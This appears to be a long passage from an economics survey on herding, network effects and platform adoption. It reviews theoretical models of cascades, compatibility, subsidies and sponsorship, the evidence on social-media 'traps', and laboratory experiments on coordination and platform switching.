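If the first person's payoff did not depend on the others, she would invest at any number above 0.47. Complementarity therefore makes her more cautious, while a record of earlier investments makes later people much less cautious. All four invest 65 per cent of the time when conditions are good and 18 per cent when they are bad.

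These people never ignore their evidence completely, because evidence drawn from a bell curve can be discouraging without limit. When the strength of evidence is limited, everyone after the first person may ignore their own, which Dasgupta calls strong herding. Suppose each person's evidence is either good or bad and is right 70 per cent of the time. The first person invests only if hers is good. If she invests, a later person's bad evidence only cancels hers, which leaves the original 60 per cent chance of success and an expected gain of 0.2, so that person invests too. The first person's evidence therefore determines whether everyone invests, however many people follow.

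Dasgupta proved that if an equilibrium with strong herding exists, it is the only equilibrium in which anyone invests. But there is always another equilibrium in which nobody invests, because people believe that others would see an unexpected investment as weak evidence of good conditions. The next person would then probably refuse, and the first investor would lose. Complementarity therefore never guarantees that people adopt a product that pays off only if everyone adopts it. When people's evidence is normally distributed, a record of earlier adopters makes the next person more likely to join, but not certain to.

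A larger group makes it harder to persuade the first person to invest. Dasgupta showed that when evidence follows a bell curve, investment can still occur in a group of any finite size if the evidence is accurate enough. It can also occur if the evidence is very poor, provided that the prior chance of good conditions is above c/(1 + c). Poor evidence helps because people who are already optimistic have little reason to act on it, so each can count on the others to invest.

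### The fear of being stranded

In Choi (1994), *Herd behavior, the "Penguin effect", and the suppression of informational diffusion*, nobody has private evidence. Users with identical preferences choose between two products in a fixed order and can't change their minds. A product's own worth is unknown until somebody uses it, and then everyone learns it. A user also gets a network benefit v(n), which rises with the total number n of people who end up on her product.

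Suppose the first of N users has chosen A, which turns out to be worth a. The second user tries B only if

(expected worth of B) − a > [v(N) − v(N − 1)] + (chance that B is worth less than a) × v(N − 1)

The term in square brackets is the second user's loss from having one fewer fellow user, the person already on A. This loss is small in a large group. The last term is her risk of being left alone on B, because if B disappoints, everyone after her will see that and choose A. Later users face a larger group on A and have fewer people left who could join them on B, so if the second user doesn't try B, nobody does.

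For example, suppose there are 100 users and each fellow user adds 0.1 to a product's value. A is known to be worth 10. B is equally likely to be worth anything from 8 to 16, so it is worth 12 on average and has a 75 per cent chance of being better. If the first user picks A, the second will pick B only if its expected advantage exceeds 0.1 + 0.25 × 9.8 = 2.55, but it is only 2. The first user also prefers A, which gives her 19.9, to B, which gives her 19.5 on average. Everyone therefore uses A, although they would have averaged 21.9 if all had used B. With ten users, the first user picks B, because she would lose less if the others chose A.

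More generally, Choi proved that the first user chooses the safer of two products with the same expected worth, because later users then have less reason to try the riskier one and leave her behind. People in a cascade rely on information from those who chose before them, but the published version, Choi (1997), stresses that the herding in this model comes from each person's wish to stop new information from appearing, since later users could act on it in ways that hurt her.

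People with identical preferences would all end up on one product here even without the network benefit, apart from at most one early user who tried the other. The network benefit affects which product they choose and whether anyone tests the alternative.

If users can choose when to adopt, the same fear can cause delay. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner called this the penguin effect, after penguins that hesitate to enter the water because each would prefer another to test it for predators. Suppose two users can adopt in any round, and a payoff is worth 10 per cent less if it comes one round later. A is worth 10, B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 24, and having the same product adds 1. If both adopt B at once, each expects 13. But a user who waits while the other tries B expects 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 25) = 15.75, so each wants the other to go first.

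In the equilibrium where both users behave alike, each has a 29 per cent chance of trying B in each round, so about half the time neither adopts in the first round. Each user's expected payoff is 12.6, which is less than the 13 they would get if neither could wait. Choi attributes this loss to the combination of learning and network benefits. Without a network benefit, a user could ignore the other's choices, so the chance to learn from them could not leave her worse off.

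### Wanting others to choose well

People can care about one another's choices without strategic complementarity. In *Herding with collective preferences* (Ali and Kartik, 2012), each person wants the others to choose the right product, as when farmers share risks or voters want the better candidate to win. The paper's assumptions rule out network effects, since a person's view of what anyone else should choose depends only on which product is better, not on how many people use it.

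We might expect such people to avoid starting a cascade, because it hides the evidence of everyone who comes later. Suppose the first person has chosen A and the second has evidence for A. If he also chooses A, a cascade begins, but if he chooses B, the next people will use their own evidence and the group will learn more.

Ali and Kartik proved that he should still choose A, as long as he expects everyone after him to act as if only their own choice mattered. When everyone's evidence is equally accurate, a cascade starts once one product leads by two choices. The evidence is least favourable to A if he chooses B and a cascade on B follows. Others then infer that two more people had evidence for B than for A, but he knows that his own evidence, which they counted for B, was for A. The true counts are equal, so even then he has no reason to want more people on B. In every other case the evidence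 he knows of favours A, and choosing A can only move later people towards it.

Everyone acting on their own best judgement is therefore an equilibrium, and in a large population it ends in a herd with probability close to one. The herd can be on the worse product, and since nobody values conformity, people herd purely on information. Ali and Kartik analyse only this equilibrium. They note that sequential elections also have equilibria in which voters ignore earlier votes, and that these can pool information well.

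### Herding by people who prefer to differ

A preference for being different can even increase herding. In Heinsalu (2019), *Herding driven by the desire to differ*, a person gets 1 for choosing the better product and loses k times the share of earlier people who made the same choice. People's evidence about which product is better can be strong or weak. The model could describe drivers who want the best route but dislike traffic.

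Suppose 20 per cent of people have strong evidence for the better product, 60 per cent weak evidence for it, 18 per cent weak evidence for the worse one and 2 per cent strong evidence for the worse one. If k = 0 and the first person chooses A, the second copies her unless he has strong evidence for B. He would usually copy her anyway, so his choice adds little evidence for A, and a third person with strong evidence for B still chooses B.

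If k = 0.15, the second person no longer copies the first when he has weak evidence for B, because his wish to differ is enough to make him follow that evidence. So if he also chooses A, he must have evidence of his own for it. After two choices of A, the odds in its favour are 16 to 1, so the third person and everyone after her choose A even with strong evidence for B. The chance that the third person ignores her evidence rises from zero to 68 per cent.

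Heinsalu's numerical example gives a rise from zero to about 98 per cent, but it appears to be mistaken. In the example k can be at most one third, but with its figures the second person would go on copying the first unless k were above 0.93. The general result holds for other figures, including those used here.

Heinsalu contrasts this effect with earlier work by Gaigl and by Eyster and colleagues, who found that moderate costs of choosing the same product as others reduce herding and improve long-run learning, while large costs make people alternate between the products. Heinsalu also shows that a wish to conform can reduce herding. When people choose a product partly to match others, their choices are weaker evidence of its quality, so a later person may rely more on her own information.

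## When uniform adoption is a loss, and what can prevent or undo it

An information cascade on the worse app is a loss because everyone in it would have been better off on the other one. A herd driven by payoffs is harder to judge, because nobody in it is mistaken and the people who gave up the app they like get to share an app with more people in return. To tell whether this herd is a loss, we have to add up what the people who prefer each app gain and give up.

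### Adding up the payoffs

In a town with two camps, A-lovers have taste +b and B-lovers have taste −b, and s now stands for the share of A-lovers minus the share of B-lovers. If everyone uses A, each person gets J from other users, while A-lovers gain b from taste and B-lovers lose b. The average payoff is J + bs. In the split outcome, each camp uses the product it prefers, so everyone gets b from taste. The adoption balance equals s, so A-lovers get Js from other users and B-lovers get −Js. The average payoff is b + Js².

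Herding on A therefore beats the split when

J(1 + s) > b

Herding on A is an equilibrium when J ≥ b, whatever s is. The two conditions agree when the camps are the same size, but otherwise either can hold without the other, as in two example towns with b = 1.

| | Herding on A | Split | Herding on B | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-leaning town (20% A-lovers, J = 2) | 1.4 | 1.72 | 2.6 | both herds |
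| A-leaning town (80% A-lovers, J = 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.29 | 0.2 | the split |

The B-leaning town can get stuck on app A even though four out of five people prefer B. The town's payoff would be higher if it split between the apps, and nearly twice as high if everyone used B, but no one who prefers B gains by switching alone.

The A-leaning town has the opposite problem. The total payoff would be highest if everyone used A, but the B-lovers won't switch. If the last B-lover in town switched to A, he would lose 0.4 and everyone else together would gain 1.6, but he has no reason to count their gain.

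A herd on the less popular product is never the best outcome. A herd on the more popular one is best when J exceeds b divided by twice the share who like it. That threshold is half the J the herd needs to prevail when people make rare mistakes. Economists describe the choice between a herd and a mix of products as a trade-off between standardization and variety. Farrell and Saloner analysed it in 1986 and found that people may standardize too little, as happens in the A-leaning town.

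These averages weight everyone's payoff equally. If everyone in the A-leaning town adopted A, each B-lover's payoff would fall from 0.52 to −0.2, while each A-lover's would rise by 0.32. The average would rise only because A-lovers outnumber B-lovers four to one.

### Too slow to change, or too quick

Timing creates further losses, even when everyone agrees which product is better. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied a new standard that people can adopt only gradually. Early adopters bear most of the losses from being incompatible with everyone else, so people may stay with the old standard when switching would be better overall ("excess inertia"). Newcomers also ignore the harm to people left on the old standard, so the new one can take over when it would be better overall to keep the old one ("excess momentum").

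For example, suppose 100 people arrive in a town each year, use one app for two years and then leave. The 100 people in their second year all use A and can't switch. Everyone has the same taste t in favor of B, J is 1, and each year's arrivals choose together. If this year's arrivals pick B, they spend one year in a town split evenly between A and B, and the next in a town where everyone uses B.

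| Change in payoff per person if this year's arrivals pick B | t = 0.2 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People already on A | −1 | −1 |
| This year's arrivals | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Each later year's arrivals | +0.8 | +1.2 |

When t is 0.2, this year's arrivals stay on A. Next year's arrivals face the same choice and also stay, so the town never changes, although the gains to just two later groups from a move to B would outweigh all the losses. When t is 0.3, this year's arrivals move to B. If the town then stops attracting newcomers, the people on A have lost five times what the movers gained.

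A's owner could prevent the move at t = 0.3 with a discount worth slightly more than 0.2 to each newcomer. In this town it would have to repeat the discount every year, because the number of people on A never grows. If payoffs depend on the number of users and the market is growing, buyers who take the discount add to the user base that later buyers want to join. Farrell and Saloner found that temporary price cuts can then keep a rival out permanently.

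### Making the products work together

People lose less by choosing the less popular product when the two products are compatible. Suppose reaching someone on the other app is worth a fraction c of reaching someone on the same app. A person then chooses A when θ + (1 − c)Jm is above zero, so the influence of other people's choices falls from J to (1 − c)J. When J = 2b, herding stops being an equilibrium once c is above one half. With full compatibility, everyone uses the app they like and still reaches everybody, for a payoff of b + J. In the B-leaning town that payoff is 3 per person, higher than the average payoff in any of the other outcomes.

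Partial compatibility can lower the average payoff. Suppose the B-leaning town has herded on B, and the apps then become compatible with c = 0.6. The A-lovers go back to A and gain 0.72 each, but the B-lovers, who are four times as numerous, lose 0.32 each because they now reach the A-lovers less easily. The average payoff falls from 2.6 to 2.49. The split gives a higher average payoff than the herd only when c is above 0.69. Farrell and Saloner similarly found in 1992 that converters between incompatible products can reduce efficiency.

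Sellers often decide whether their products will be compatible. In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), buyers first form expectations about the size of each firm's network, and firms then choose how much to sell. In equilibrium, those expectations are correct. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and so it does dominate.

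In an example based on their formulas, two firms have no production costs. The amounts buyers would pay for the product itself are spread evenly downwards from 9, with one buyer per unit of price, and a large network adds 15 to what each buyer would pay.

| | Incompatible, and buyers expect firm 1 to dominate | Compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit | 144 | 64 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0 | 64 |
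| Buyers' gain (value minus price) | 72 | 128 |
| Total | 216 | 256 |

When the products are incompatible, firm 1 sells 12 units at a price of 12, and firm 2 would have to pay people to take its product. When they are compatible, each firm sells 8 units at a price of 8. Firm 1 opposes compatibility, although it would raise total surplus by 40. Firm 2 can't pay firm 1 enough to agree, because compatibility would reduce their combined profit by 16. But firm 2 would be willing to spend 50 on making the products compatible, which is more than the gain in total surplus.

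Katz and Shapiro found the same pattern more generally. Firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. The firms' joint incentive to make their products compatible is too weak because buyers get part of the benefit.

### Paying people to switch

A subsidy can move a town from one equilibrium to another without changing the payoffs in either. If the B-leaning town is stuck on A, the B-lovers will switch by themselves once A's share drops below 75 per cent, so paying slightly more than a quarter of the town to use B is enough. Each B-lover who is paid needs a little over 2, because switching alone loses them 2. The other B-lovers follow, then the A-lovers, and the payments can stop. Jeffrey Rohlfs made a similar argument in 1974, recounted in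 *Subsidising Network Technology Adoption* (2012), that early adopters of a new network need a subsidy until it reaches critical mass.

The move lowers each A-lover's payoff from 3 to 1 and raises each B-lover's from 1 to 3. The B-lovers gain enough in total to compensate the A-lovers.

Dong and Wu analysed a subsidy that rises with the number of existing adopters. If the network can sustain itself once it is large, a government can withdraw the subsidy after adoption passes the critical mass. They cite Crouzet and colleagues, who found that a temporary cash shortage in India permanently raised the use of electronic payments.

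The A-leaning town would need a permanent payment, because everyone using A is not an equilibrium there without one. Dong and Wu set the payment equal to the benefit each adopter brings to other users. In the adoption game this benefit is Jam, the same amount a person already gets from the crowd, so the payment doubles the weight of other people's choices. In the A-leaning town this effectively raises J from 0.8 to 1.6, which makes herding on A an equilibrium.

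The split also remains an equilibrium, though only just, so the payment alone doesn't move the town. But the payment makes the potential function V equal to the average payoff before payments and taxes. Under the logit rule for mistakes, the town then spends most of the long run in the outcome with the highest such average. This assumes the government can raise the money without distorting other choices, and the town may again take a very long time to reach that outcome.

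A seller can also choose the order in which people buy. Parakhonyak and Vikander (2013), in *Optimal Sales Schemes for Network Goods*, compared selling to everyone at once with selling to groups in turn. Suppose each of two customers values a product at anything from 0 to 2, gains another 1 if the other buys too, and buys if she expects more than 1.5 in total. If they choose at the same time, each buys half the time, for one sale on average. If one goes first and the other sees her choice, average sales rise to 1.19. The first customer is more willing to buy because her purchase raises the second's chance of buying from 25 to 75 per cent.

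Parakhonyak and Vikander proved that serving customers one by one maximises expected sales for any number of customers. When customers differ in how much they care about others' choices, the seller should start with those who care least. The proof assumes network effects weak enough to leave only one equilibrium, so the result is a better guide to launching a product than to displacing one that everyone already uses.

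### Leaving it to the owner

If B has an owner, the owner could pay people to switch. In a B-leaning town of 100 people, it would have to pay 26 of them about 2 each, or about 52 in total. Once everyone was on B, it could charge each person 1 and collect 100, and nobody would switch back alone to avoid the charge. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in the 1990s that entrepreneurs have a reason to end an inefficient equilibrium, and that owners can take account of much of the benefit users bring to one another.

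Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, examined when this works. They use "sponsor" for an owner who can invest in promoting a technology. Suppose one group chooses between A and B today and another group chooses tomorrow, and tomorrow's buyers value using the same technology as today's buyers at 5. A costs 7 to make today and 10 tomorrow, while B costs 10 today and 8 tomorrow.

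If neither technology has a sponsor, both sell at cost. Today's buyers choose A and tomorrow's follow them. This is the cheaper result, since A costs 17 in total and B costs 18.

If both have sponsors, each sponsor will sell at a loss today to profit tomorrow. The winner can charge tomorrow's buyers up to its rival's cost plus 5, so A could charge 13 and earn 3 per sale, while B could charge 15 and earn 7. A's sponsor is therefore willing to cut today's price to 4 and B's to 3, so B wins. Tomorrow's cost difference of 2 counts twice because it adds 2 to B's future profit per sale and takes 2 from A's.

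If only B has a sponsor, B can win even when it is clearly worse. For example, if B cost 12 today and 20 in total, while A cost 7 today and 17 in total, B's sponsor could still sell B for 5 today while A sold at its cost of 7.

These results match Katz and Shapiro's general findings. The technology that is superior today has the advantage when neither technology has a sponsor. If only one has a sponsor, that technology has the advantage, and if both do, the advantage goes to the one that will be superior tomorrow. *An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested the case with one sponsor in the laboratory and found that buyers behaved much as predicted, though support for the theory overall was mixed.

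Even a sole owner may not be able to afford to charge the right prices. Suppose a network costs 10 to build and three groups would each get 4 from it, but only if all three join. It is worth building, since the total benefit is 12. Each group takes full account of the others if its price is the cost minus what the other two gain, or 10 − 8 = 2. The owner would then collect 6 and lose 4. An owner who has to break even must charge more, and without knowing how much each group values the network, may set a price that drives away a group that ought to join.

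### Moving together

People could also escape a bad equilibrium by agreeing to leave at the same time. Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt described one method, a conditional contract, in 1983. B's seller could promise the B-leaning town to pay anyone who switches more than 2 if fewer than 30 per cent of the town joins. Each B-lover should then switch whatever she expects others to do, and if they all switch, the seller pays nothing. Such contracts are rare, perhaps because buyers doubt that a failed seller could pay everyone at once.

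If people choose in turn and all know that everyone prefers B, they may not need a contract. Farrell and Saloner showed in 1985 that the last person will choose B if the others have, so the person before her can safely choose B, and so on back to the first. This argument is convincing for two people, but with thousands the first has to trust a very long chain of reasoning.

A standards body changes what people expect others to choose, without changing anyone's payoffs. That is enough when everyone wants to make the same choice and only needs to know which one. When members prefer different standards, each side may hold out in the hope that the other gives up. Farrell and Saloner modelled this as a war of attrition in 1988. They found that a committee is slower than letting one side start a bandwagon, but more likely to produce agreement and better overall.

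Agreeing on a single alternative matters because rival alternatives can protect the incumbent. In *Splintering and Inertia in Network Industries*, Kretschmer (2007) models two potential adopters who don't know each other's preferences. Enthusiasts are willing to adopt a new technology early to persuade the other person to follow, while followers adopt only after someone else has. When there is one new technology, enthusiasts always move early in the equilibrium he studies. When there are two equally good but incompatible ones, an enthusiast may wait for fear that the other person is about to choose differently. If half of all people are enthusiasts and a tenth are followers, his formula then gives a 70 per cent chance that an enthusiast moves early. A second technology can still be worth having when tastes differ, because it raises the chance that someone will like at least one.

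Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, ran an experiment with real payments involving the proposed US ban on TikTok. People valued other social apps substantially more if all users left TikTok at once than if only they left. A person's reluctance to leave by herself therefore understates her willingness to join a general move.

People who can use both products don't have to agree on a date to switch. A B-lover who leaves a herd on A by herself loses 2(J − b), but if she keeps A and adds B, she has only the trouble of a second account. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, followed 276,431 academics on X, formerly Twitter, and found that 18 per cent had opened an account on the rival network Bluesky by December 2024. An academic's chance of joining roughly doubled within a day of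 a contact joining and returned to normal within a week.

Quelle and colleagues used a Brazilian court order that suspended X in August 2024 to separate influence from similar people reacting to the same news. They compared academics outside Brazil who had Brazilian contacts with those who had none. They concluded that a single contact was usually enough to prompt a move, whereas threshold models such as Granovetter's often require several. They attribute this to people keeping both accounts, which removed the need to coordinate.

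The study counts new Bluesky accounts, not departures from X. By early 2025, only 19 per cent of the academics who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, and those who had joined were more active on X than those who had not. The study is therefore good evidence that a second network can get started, but it provides little evidence about whether people will abandon the first.

### Products people use but wish did not exist

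Both apps in the messaging game are useful, but some products may leave most people worse off than if nobody had them. Suppose x is the share of people using a social network, and a person gets −2 + x if she uses it and −3x if she doesn't. When nobody else uses it, she gets 0 by staying out and −2 by joining, so she stays out. When everyone else uses it, she gets −3 by staying out and −1 by joining, so she joins, even though she would get 0 if nobody used it.

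Her payoff from using the network exceeds her payoff from not using it by 4x − 2, which equals 2m. This is the same advantage that A has over B in the messaging game for a person with no private taste and J = 1. She would make the same choices in both cases, but her payoff is 1 in a herd on a messaging app and −1 in a herd on this network. An observer therefore can't tell from people's choices alone whether a herd helps or harms them.

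Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, call a product a trap if many people feel pressed to use it because others do, but would prefer that it didn't exist. They tested for such traps by asking more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram. Students said how much they would have to be paid to give up a platform for four weeks. The researchers later drew a random offer and made it only if a student's answer implied that she would accept, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, summarise the results.

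| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave while others stay | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone taking part on campus, including themselves, to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

The top row is the standard measure of a product's value to its users, and by that measure both platforms are valuable. The third row has the opposite sign. People who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more than users did, and 83 per cent of those who didn't use TikTok would have paid something to have it gone. Among users who wished their platform didn't exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for still using it.

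The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average is small and fewer than half of users would rather everyone left. Some answers also conflict, since only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, but 60 per cent put a negative value on its presence on campus. Losing an app at one university for a month is different from losing it everywhere, and students may not be typical users.

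A trap weakens the case for leaving the problem to the owner. An owner who subsidises early adopters considers the benefit they bring to other users, because those users will pay for it, but has no reason to consider the harm to people who stay out. That harm helps the owner by pushing them to join. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore favour restricting design features that make people afraid of being left out, even where platforms compete. A complete ban would also take TikTok away from the 40 per cent of its users who don't want it gone.

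## What laboratory experiments show

Observers can only estimate how strong the tastes of TikTok and Instagram users are. In a laboratory, experimenters can create tastes by paying some participants more for choosing A and others more for choosing B. They can also set how much each person earns for matching the others, so J and b are both amounts of money they have chosen. They can then test whether groups herd once J reaches b, whether the split outcome survives beyond that point, and whether groups settle on the better product.

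### A benchmark from calculating players

Eaton and Krause (2005), in *Coordination Cascades*, worked out how fully rational people would behave. Their model has two goods, two types of people with opposite tastes, and a payoff that rises with the share of others who chose the same good. The setup matches the half-and-half town, except that people choose one at a time.

Eaton and Krause simulated thirty people, fifteen of each type, and used no human participants. For each setting, they ran 10,000 random orders in which each simulated person chose once. Each knew her own taste, the earlier choices and how many people were still to come, and reasoned backwards from the last person in line. Eaton and Krause counted how often the group reached a point after which everyone chose the same good whatever their taste.

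| J as a multiple of b | Share of runs in which such a herd formed |
|---|---|
| 1.2 or less | 0% |
| 1.3 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 18% |
| 1.8 | 70% |
| 2.0 | 84% |
| 2.1 or more | 100% |

Everyone choosing the same good is an equilibrium of the simultaneous game once J reaches b, but by these figures a herd becomes certain only when J is about 2b. The choice facing someone who prefers B and goes second, after the first person has picked A, shows why. If she picks A and everyone after her does the same, she gets J − b. If she picks B, the two goods are tied and the third person's taste decides the outcome, so she gets b + J or b − J with equal probability, an average of b. Picking A is therefore better for her only if J is above 2b.

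The calculation appears to contain a slip. At J = 2.5b, Eaton and Krause have the first three people choose the good they prefer and everyone from the fourth onwards join whichever good is ahead. But if the first two people choose A, a third who prefers B knows that the fourth will pick A whatever she does. She would get 1.5b from A and −1.5b from B, so she should pick A too. By the same reasoning, the second person should copy the first, and the whole group would end up on one good. Eaton and Krause instead report that one person ends up on the other good in 77 per cent of runs. The slip probably makes the percentages for weaker J too low as well.

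### People follow more readily than they lead

Real participants look less far ahead. Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested a 1985 model by Farrell and Saloner. Two people start on an old platform, and each privately learns a number θ between 0 and 10 that measures her taste for a new one. Each gets 7 if both stay and θ + 2 if both move. If only one moves, the mover gets θ and the other gets 5. Each person can move in the first or second stage, but nobody can move back.

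Someone with θ = 4 earns 7 if both players stay and 6 if both move, so she would prefer that both stay. But if the other player has already moved, she earns 6 by following and 5 by staying, so she should follow despite her preference. Someone with θ below 3 should stay whatever the other player does, and only people with θ above 6 should move first.

Once one participant had moved, the other usually moved too, much as the theory predicts. But people who should have moved first often waited, and their reluctance depended on how much they would lose if nobody followed. Comparing people's own preferences with their benefit from matching others therefore predicts fairly well who will join a move that has begun, but less well whether anyone will begin it.

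Free, non-binding messages before the first stage made the pairs more efficient, but in the analysis by Heggedal and colleagues, insuring people who lead alone and subsidising a joint move both reduced efficiency. The insurance resembles the conditional contract that Dybvig and Spatt proposed, so a remedy that works for fully rational buyers may do worse with real ones.

### Does the split survive?

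In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) had groups choose repeatedly between two platforms. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* (2012), each group had four or eight players, half "triangles" and half "squares", and played four sets of fifteen periods. Like buyers and sellers, players gain when more people of the other type use their platform and lose when more of their own type do.

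The researchers chose payoffs meant to make half of the markets converge on one platform and leave the other half divided. Nearly all the markets converged, including those where the two platforms were identical. The theory usually predicts convergence when nobody has a private taste for either platform.

They next gave players private tastes by paying each type more on a different platform. Divided markets then appeared, but only when these extra payments clearly outweighed the advantage of the better platform. So the split can survive among real people whose tastes differ enough. The experiment does not show where the boundary lies in terms of J and b, however, because the researchers varied taste relative to quality and players lost money when others of their own type joined their platform.

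The experiment by Lim and Neary comes closer to the adoption game, and in one of its versions no group stayed at the split.

### Head starts and better products

Hossain and Morgan's earlier paper, *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), tested whether a group can get stuck on a worse platform. Eighty people played in groups of four for fifteen periods at a time. In the first five periods only one platform was available, usually the worse one. Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), reported that every market converged, none of them on the worse platform. Even when the better platform arrived late and cost more to join, it had 90 per cent of the market after four periods. *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, counted sixty such markets and concluded that the theory of getting stuck "probably should be laid to rest".

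The experiment's design makes this result less surprising. In one version, each player earned 9 if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one, while a player who switched alone earned 1. But the same four people met every period, all of them could see which platform was better, and anybody could move back one period later. Payoffs also depended only on who was on each platform at that moment, so early use did not itself raise later payoffs. In Arthur's model, by contrast, early users stay and make the product better for everyone who comes later. The experiment therefore tests whether an early monopoly can keep a group on the worse platform through the players' expectations alone.

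Even this finding depends on details of the payoffs. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with 48 Norwegian students and got nearly the same result. They then gave 60 other students a version with one payoff changed. A player now earned 19 instead of 8 (or 20 instead of 9 in a second version) if she was on the worse platform with both players of the other type and nobody else of her own type. No equilibrium includes this situation, so by standard theory the change should not matter.

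| Platform available in the first five periods | Better platform's share, original payoffs | Better platform's share, changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The worse one | 93% | 24% |
| The better one | 99% | 51% |

The shares are averages over the last ten periods of the final set, for the version in which the better platform was also the cheaper one. Coordination collapsed, and an early monopoly for the worse platform weakened it further. The groups reached no stable outcome, not even on the worse platform, and 27 per cent of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat choices that had paid well before, so an occasional large reward kept drawing them back to the worse platform.

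In the messaging game, players have no reason to want to be the only user of their type. That incentive matters more for marketplaces and dating sites, where a seller may do best on a platform with many buyers and no other sellers.

### Two camps that must agree

Kearns, Judd and colleagues, in *Behavioral experiments on biased voting in networks* (2009), studied larger groups with opposed tastes. Thirty-six students at computers each chose red or blue. They had one minute, in which they could change colour as often as they liked, but each saw only the choices of the students she was linked to. If all 36 agreed within the minute, a student earned $1.25 for her preferred colour and $0.75 for the other, or $1.50 and $0.50 in games with stronger tastes. Otherwise nobody earned anything.

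Every player was better off agreeing on either colour than not agreeing at all, so unanimity on either colour was an equilibrium. Only 55 of the 81 games reached unanimity.

| Arrangement | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Two camps of 18, links placed at random | 11 of 27 |
| Two camps of 18, a few people with many links | 20 of 27 |
| The best-connected 6, 9 or 14 people against everyone else | 24 of 27 |

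Stubbornness explains few of the failures to agree. Someone held out against all of their neighbours for more than the last two seconds in only five games, and most of the other failed games ran out of time. Strong tastes on both sides made agreement less likely (14 of 27 games) than mild tastes on both sides (19 of 27). Agreement was most common when one camp cared strongly and the other mildly (22 of 27), and the camp that cared more won 18 of those 22 games. This fits the logit rule for mistakes, which adds up the strength of people's tastes, better than a rule that only counts how many people prefer each product.

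A second result goes against both rules. In all 24 successful games with a well-connected minority, the whole group adopted the minority's colour, even when the minority was only six people. The majority's colour usually led in the first seconds, until the majority's members saw that their most visible neighbours were choosing the other one. Models in which everyone responds to the whole population cannot represent this kind of influence.

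Where the links ran also mattered when neither camp was better connected. Groups agreed in 14 of 18 games when most links ran between the camps, but in 17 of 36 when links ran mostly within the camps or were balanced. This is consistent with Morris's theory of cohesive groups, because people surrounded by others who share their taste have less reason to give it up. In a separate experiment, 240 people played repeated games of conflicting preferences. Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2019) found that computer models predicted behaviour better on less random networks (*An experimental study of network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*).

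In *Integration and Diversity*, Sanjeev Goyal, Penélope Hernández, Angel Sánchez and colleagues compared groups whose members could choose their contacts with groups whose members could not. When the experimenters linked everyone to everyone else, participants conformed to the majority's preferred action. When participants chose their own links, the majority and the minority tended to keep to different actions, although total payoffs would have been highest if everyone had followed the majority. This suggests that a split between messaging apps is more likely to last if people can decide whom they write to.

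### Herds on payoffs and herds on evidence

Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2007), in *Herding with and without payoff externalities*, compared the two kinds of herding directly. In an online experiment with more than 2,400 participants, the members of each group of 20 chose in turn between investments A and B. One investment was worth 10 points and the other nothing, and there was a 55 per cent chance that A was the good one. Each person saw the earlier choices and received a private tip that was right 60 per cent of the time, so participants differed in their evidence but not in their tastes. Points were tickets in a lottery for prizes of 1,000 euros.

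In the basic version nobody gained by matching others. Cascade theory predicts that a long run of the same choice should soon begin and never end, but the average group's choices formed about ten runs. Only 34 per cent of people who should have ignored their own tip and followed the crowd did so. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had found 73 per cent in 1997, in groups of six with simpler odds. Drehmann and colleagues attribute the gap to their longer sequences and to the uneven odds. Once somebody has made a choice that makes no sense in theory, later players trust the earlier choices less. Management consultants, who played in separate groups, followed the crowd only 16 per cent of the time.

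Another version paid each person 1 point for every other member who made the same choice. Only the groups with this network benefit produced outcomes near unanimity. A tip for B makes B worth about 1 point more than A, and a tip for A makes A worth about 2.9 points more than B. If people look only at their tip and the current count, a lead of two for A outweighs a tip for B, and a lead of three for B outweighs a tip for A. These leads are Arthur's barriers, and they are very close to the starting point.

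The lead after two choices therefore predicted the final majority well, with a correlation of 0.86. At 0.4 points per match, the barriers are three and eight choices away, and the correlation was 0.28. With no payment for matching, it was 0.08. Even the groups with the strongest incentive to match averaged 4.5 runs of identical choices, so some people went against a lead they should have followed.

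The participants also seemed to pay more attention to earlier choices than to later ones. When Drehmann and colleagues paid people only for matches with those who chose *after* them, behaviour did not differ significantly from the version without payments. Someone who looked ahead would have tried to start a herd or join one that would last. This is evidence against Eaton and Krause's farsighted players and for Arthur's simpler buyers, who consider only earlier choices. However, people who choose an app again each month have more opportunity to learn to look ahead than the participants did.

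### How large a committed minority must be

Once a group has settled on one choice, a few people who refuse to conform may be able to get it to switch. Damon Centola and colleagues tested this online in 2018. Groups of 20 to 30 people earned money by agreeing on a name for a picture with one partner at a time. After a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added people instructed to always push a different one. Groups switched to the new name when this committed minority was about a quarter or more of the group, and kept the old name when it was smaller.

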